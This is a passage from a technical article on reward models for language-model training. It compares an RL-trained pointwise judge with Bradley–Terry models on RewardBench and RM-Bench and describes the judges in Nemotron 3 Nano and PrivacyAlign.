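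Any absolute meaning in the scores must come from elsewhere. The judge follows written criteria, for example that 8 to 10 means an answer fully addresses the question, and adds its own for each prompt. Before the reinforcement learning, Jian and colleagues also trained it to imitate scored judgements by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, so the method still relies on ratings, though not human ones.

They compared the judge with Bradley–Terry models built on the same Qwen3 networks and the same preference data.

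| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bradley–Terry | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, judge | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.9 | 73.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, Bradley–Terry | 89.9 | 70.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, judge | 87.2 | 80.3 | 73.0 |

The Bradley–Terry models scored higher than the judge on RewardBench, but the judge scored much higher on RM-Bench, especially on the hard pairs. Reasoning before scoring may explain much of the judge's lead on RM-Bench, since even the untrained networks, which also write an explanation before they score, beat the Bradley–Terry models there. We can't tell from these results how much the pointwise scores contributed.

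When the reward models chose the best of eight answers from the small Qwen3-4B, the 8-billion-parameter judge's picks won 20.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 14.7% for the Bradley–Terry model's picks and 14.2% for random ones. When the answers came from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, both models' picks won about 59.9%.

Jian and colleagues also flipped some of the preference labels at random. When they flipped half the labels, the Bradley–Terry model fell to chance, but the judge recovered after an initial drop. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information about which answer is better, so the judge must have relied on what it had already learned from the larger model and from its original training.

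Other recent judges learn from both kinds of label directly. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on a small open model, describes a judge that reads two answers together and reasons about both. It then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. Its training reward depends on how all three scores compare with the labels. The judge in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) marks each answer "yes" or "no" for leaking private information, then gives a preference from −2 to 2. The target for the preference is the average of the annotators' votes, and the judge sees each pair in both orders so that it can't exploit the answers' positions.

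A comparison can't replace an absolute judgement such as the leak label, since both answers may leak. But these judges output the scores and the preference separately, much as separate heads would. The format allows a judge to give the first answer a 4 and the second a 3, and then rank the second higher. The combined loss with a single output rules out such contradictions, because both the rating and the preference come from the same reward.
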